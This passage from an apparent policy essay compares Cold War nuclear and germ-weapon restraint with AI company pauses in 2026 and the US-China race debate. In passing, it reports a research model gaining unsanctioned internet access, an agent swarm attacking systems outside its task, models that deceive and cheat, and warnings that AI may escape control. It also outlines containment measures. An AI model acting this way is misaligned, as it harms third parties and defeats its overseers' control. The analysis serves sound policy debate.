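Neither side invoked a foreign rival. OpenAI did not say that the information might help China, and the researchers blamed corporate interests. The dismissals are therefore not an example of objectors being accused of disloyalty to their civilisation, but they do show that a company can restrict what its staff tell outsiders without citing an enemy. Trade secrets and employees' duty of trust are enough, much as the promises made for the laser were enough at Livermore. Chinese laboratories do copy American models, so a rival might make such restrictions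 stricter or easier to defend, but this case offers no evidence that it did.

The three lost less than Oppenheimer did, because a dismissal by one company does not bar a researcher from working at the others. They also received less due process. OpenAI has published only its conclusion, whereas Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing with witnesses, and the commission published the transcript within weeks. Historians later used the transcript to show what was wrong with the hearing.

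METR had already published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so outsiders did get to check that incident. The next investigation may be harder, because evaluators depend on frank answers from employees. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, employees who don't know which answer led to three colleagues losing their jobs have a reason to say less.

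## When builders slowed down despite the rival

Rivalry narratives do not always override caution. The governments that punished some of their scientific critics also adopted part of what other critics wanted. Between 1958 and 1969, while its leaders regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal enemy, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, gave up testing them in the open air, and abandoned germ warfare. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their strongest models during a race.

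### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

In June 1957 Strauss took Teller and Lawrence to see Eisenhower, and they told him that a few more years of testing would produce hydrogen bombs with almost no fallout. After Sputnik, Eisenhower gathered science advisers of his own. In the spring of 1958 most of them concluded that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that a testing halt by both sides would help keep it there.

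The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958, just after finishing one series and just before the Americans began their own. Eisenhower didn't follow, but he proposed that scientists work out whether anyone could police a ban. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions as small as 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful tremors. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once talks on a treaty began. The United States and Britain stopped when the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too.

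The three countries gave up only test explosions. American factories kept making proven designs, and the US stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961. Los Alamos used tiny experiments, each releasing less fission energy than a pound of TNT, to check that warheads would not go off by accident.

Nobody built the 170 stations. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegates that, judging by new data from Nevada, small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Then Albert Latter of RAND calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavern would make its signal about 300 times weaker. Bethe wanted a ban, but he checked the theory, found it sound, and had to explain it to the Soviet side in Geneva. The talks stalled over how many inspections a year would be enough.

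Eisenhower let the formal pledge lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before testing again. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and the Paris summit collapsed. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the United States and would endanger the talks. Khrushchev replied in a speech at dinner afterwards, telling Sakharov to leave politics to the politicians.

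The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It set off more than fifty in about two months, including the largest ever, a 50-megaton bomb that Sakharov helped to design. The Americans resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

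No Soviet test from the 34-month halt has come to light, so both sides seem to have kept their word while it lasted. But the Soviet government secretly prepared a huge test series while its diplomats were still negotiating, and the American laboratories were not ready to respond. This is the best example for people who distrust voluntary pauses. However, the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union when the halt ended, so the surprise did not change who was ahead.

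### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted a test ban but still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Khrushchev offered two or three a year. Kennedy's negotiators had asked for eight to ten and came down to seven. In the summer of 1963 the two sides avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Western governments had suggested something similar in 1959, and Sakharov had urged the idea on the minister in charge of Soviet bomb work in 1962. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in ten days that July, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

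The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States could therefore check Soviet compliance without trusting the Soviet government or sending inspectors. American aircraft had been collecting radioactive dust since the 1940s, and a week after the treaty took effect the United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites to detect nuclear flashes.

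American scientists testified on both sides. Teller and John Foster, the director of Livermore, told senators that the ban would weaken the country, partly because it would hinder work on missile defences. York and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the ban. By then, the campaign against fallout had persuaded parents who had read about strontium in children's teeth that the tests should stop. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize on the day the treaty took effect.

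The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty only on conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the treaty would prolong America's technological superiority because the Soviets would learn more slowly from underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States then exploded about 700 more devices underground before it stopped testing in 1992.

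The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it ended open-air testing by all three countries that signed it, so the two rival governments could keep competing without poisoning their own citizens. It also shows that a rival may accept a limit even when the other side says openly that the limit will preserve its lead. Khrushchev had his own reasons to accept, since his largest bombs were more powerful than any the Americans had tested, and the ban made it hard for them to match that power.

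### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The 1969 decision was unilateral. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had learned about the American programme while working for the government's arms control agency in 1963. A common argument for germ weapons was that they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best reason for a rich country not to develop them, because doing so would show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale. He helped organise a petition against chemical and biological weapons, which about 5,000 scientists had signed by early 1967. Two years later, he sent papers on the subject to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser.

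By then the army had tested the weapons on animals over the Pacific and found that they could cover very large areas, so Nixon was giving up weapons that had worked in tests. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review, and the president's science advisers recommended getting rid of the weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, and three months later he extended the order to toxins. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is an argument about r and C. In private he gave the other part of the calculation, which was nuclear retaliation. His speechwriter William Safire recalled asking what would happen if an enemy used germs on Americans, and Nixon said "we'll nuke 'em".

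In terms of the break-even rule, Nixon had concluded that Δq was close to zero. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly improved its chances by adding anthrax, whatever the Soviet Union did, so even a small risk was not worth taking.

Nobody could check compliance with President Nixon's order ending the US biological weapons programme, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either. The Soviet government signed the convention and then built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation. CIA officers also violated Nixon's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which came to light in 1975. The Soviet programme was a serious breach, but the only people it is known to have killed in large numbers were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The United States lost nothing it needed by giving up its biological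 weapons when the Soviet Union did not.

Nixon and Kennedy could show restraint because they had nuclear weapons to fall back on if the rival cheated. People who expect advanced AI to overturn the military balance think a country that fell behind in AI would have nothing to fall back on. Anyone who doubts that forecast can point out that nuclear weapons remain a deterrent.

### The pauses of 2026

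The AI companies' pauses were much shorter than the moratorium, and each company acted alone.

| Company | Dates | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January, announced on 30 November | Pretraining of its next model |

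Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the second pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the eleven days and the weeks after them, OpenAI moved frontier training off the live internet, had its strongest models continually test their own containment, and set up a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI would have had the same reason to make these repairs after the accident if it had no competitors, but having competitors did not stop it.

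Anthropic delayed training without being prompted by an accident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also held back new launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

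Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to advanced AI. They estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the postponement. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use what it learns when pretraining starts.

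In the same model, the 14-day wait has a much larger effect. Lifland and his colleagues expect that if Anthropic kept it up as AI speeds up AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it applies to every new AI model, so its effects accumulate.

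Both judgements can be right, because a company can lose six weeks of a three-month commercial lead without delaying the whole field by more than a few days. Anthropic also had other reasons to delay pretraining besides putting off dangerous AI. If it spends the time making its weights hard to steal and its next model easier to control, the benefit could be large even though dangerous AI arrives hardly any later. Outsiders will be able to judge that only after January.

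### Amodei's plan and its condition

Amodei had argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

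He had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that studying the alignment of the models available in 2023 would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study. He thought "an extra year or two", used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps. First, every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued four companies over the idea, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic,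 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, China would take the lead, and Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this would put the world in "grave danger". He expects that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks American companies were avoiding and, if they survived those risks, could dominate the democracies by force.

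A lead therefore gives companies a limited amount of time to spend on safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants an extra 12 to 24 months for alignment. A 12-month lead would cover only the shortest delay he wants, and a 6-month lead would cover a quarter of the longest. Companies that used up their whole lead would be level with their rival, and in the race models precautions are lowest when competitors are level.

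Amodei's answer is to widen the American lead. In the September essay he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the rental of computers abroad. Anthropic's earlier paper estimated that such measures could secure the lead he wants, 12 to 24 months, by 2028, but the danger he described was six to twelve months away. A slower American frontier might also slow Chinese companies a little, since they would have less to copy, but nobody has measured how much.

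*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

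### Critics who want a longer stop

Lifland thinks the condition defeats the purpose. He believes it would take many years of slower work to make the risk very small, and no plausible American lead is that long. The rest therefore depends on an agreement with China, which can't be treated as a final step. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

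So he accepts a version of the condition too, but only after diplomacy has failed. The order matters, because a government that says in advance how much it will slow down, and that its rival must stay behind, has less to offer in a negotiation. In 1958 the United States more or less paused nuclear testing first, and the Soviets halted theirs in return. But no treaty followed, and Khrushchev chose when the halt ended.

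Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never defines a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and better test scores do not by themselves give a country more drones. He also thinks the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei describes AI as something that may escape human control when he writes about safety, but as obedient to the Chinese government when he writes about China. The contradiction is only partial, since Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. Finally, Bauschard cites a 2025 report by *Foreign Policy*'s research arm, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American laboratories before it was too late. In that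 case, a wide lead would allow more time for safety work but also give China a motive to act quickly.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI policy closely, reads Amodei's second essay as milder about China. Amodei argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees but objects to Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic says it leads in order to get other companies to adopt better practices, but he argues that its lead also speeds up their progress towards superintelligence, and he thinks the best practices on offer are nowhere near good enough.

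### Critics who want no slowing at all

President Trump answered Amodei's first essay within a day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a Los Angeles conference, to say that robots would not take over the world. Trump's reply implies that r is nearly zero and D is as large as possible, so a slowdown would gain nothing.

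Although Trump denied that there was anything to slow down for, his government had already forced Anthropic in June to withdraw its two most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards against hacking. It used export control law because it had no AI safety law to use. In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauds in his second essay.

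David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, made a different objection. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and said he would support them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they wanted rules that would handicap newer competitors, and that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. His suspicion may be fair, but his offer to support a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the idea that any American delay helps China.

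In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), Elliot Leavy argues that the plan threatens both ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, and making the freely downloadable model on which everyone else builds. Inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can recall a faulty model are incompatible with a model anyone can copy. China already leads the market for downloadable models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy is right that the plan suits companies like Anthropic that keep their models to themselves. But losing the market for downloadable models would do commercial and diplomatic harm, which would not by itself justify a risk of the size Amodei describes.

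### What safety costs the lead

Few of the people arguing about America's lead over China in AI have tried to work out how much of it safety rules would use up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power, worth a lead of one to two years. Two non-profit groups, METR and Apollo Research, were then testing public models on budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, while the next big training run might cost $25 billion or more. Allowing for delay and staff time, the post estimated that the bills then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of a training run, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1%. By that estimate, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.8.

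If ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, and every doubling adds the same amount of time, then a fall from 10 times to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. If the estimate is too low and safety adds 10% to the cost, the lead shrinks by two weeks to a month. Selling China advanced chips would shorten it far more. The post cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large sales could cut the advantage to about twofold, which by the same method would leave a lead of four to seven months.

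These figures cover paperwork, testing and audits, but the proposals of late 2026 go further. Lifland's group estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait before using each new model for research would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Those delays would use up between a sixth and five-sixths of a 6 to 12-month lead. Paperwork, testing and audits burden builders very little, so anyone who opposes them because of China needs a better argument. The objection about China is serious for measures that would slow development substantially, because they would use up a large part of the lead.

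Some safety work also protects the lead. According to the blog post, rules meant to stop a hostile AI from breaking out of a data centre also stop spies from breaking in. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for its delay. Stolen weights would save a Chinese laboratory much more than six weeks.

### What voters say

Polls suggest that Americans want to stay ahead in AI but would still choose safety if they had to. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% answered 6 or more, with 37% choosing 10. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or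 not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The two surveys used different scales, so they don't show that enthusiasm has fallen.

Neither question mentioned a downside. The April 2026 survey by Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the lead in AI, and a majority chose stricter rules. Even then, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A similar survey in March 2025 also found majorities for stricter rules and for slowing China's AI.

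These results are more striking because many Americans think China is ahead in AI. When Pew asked which country was ahead, 36% said China, 12% said the United States and a third were unsure, although most specialists put American models several months in front. In 1960 a supposed Soviet lead helped to win support for more missiles, but most voters now still want the rules. This evidence is limited, because different people answered the two surveys and anyone can prefer safety in a survey without giving anything up. The polls do show that politicians who cite China against safety rules are not simply following the public.

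### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials took offence at Amodei's condition. The commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, described it as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). The clearest complaint came from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, who said that Amodei wants controls on chips, computing power and models to slow China down and widen the American lead, even though he says that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation.

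There is a precedent for combining export controls with arms agreements. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still signed the 1963 test ban and the germ weapons treaty. But in 1963 neither side was asking the other to accept permanent inferiority in nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders were free to build as many bombs as they could afford. China is less likely to accept a slowdown whose stated purpose includes keeping it behind in AI.

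The foreign ministry was more diplomatic. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global rules for AI (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, *Global Times*, 2026). China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, November 2026).

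The most surprising statement appeared the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, calling it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

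If the party's leaders believe this, they have their own reason to stop, which weakens the replacement argument. But the essay does not commit the party to anything, and China would gain if such warnings persuaded only Americans to slow down. A report over the new hotline about an accident in a Chinese laboratory would be better evidence than another essay, because Beijing would have to admit something it would rather hide.
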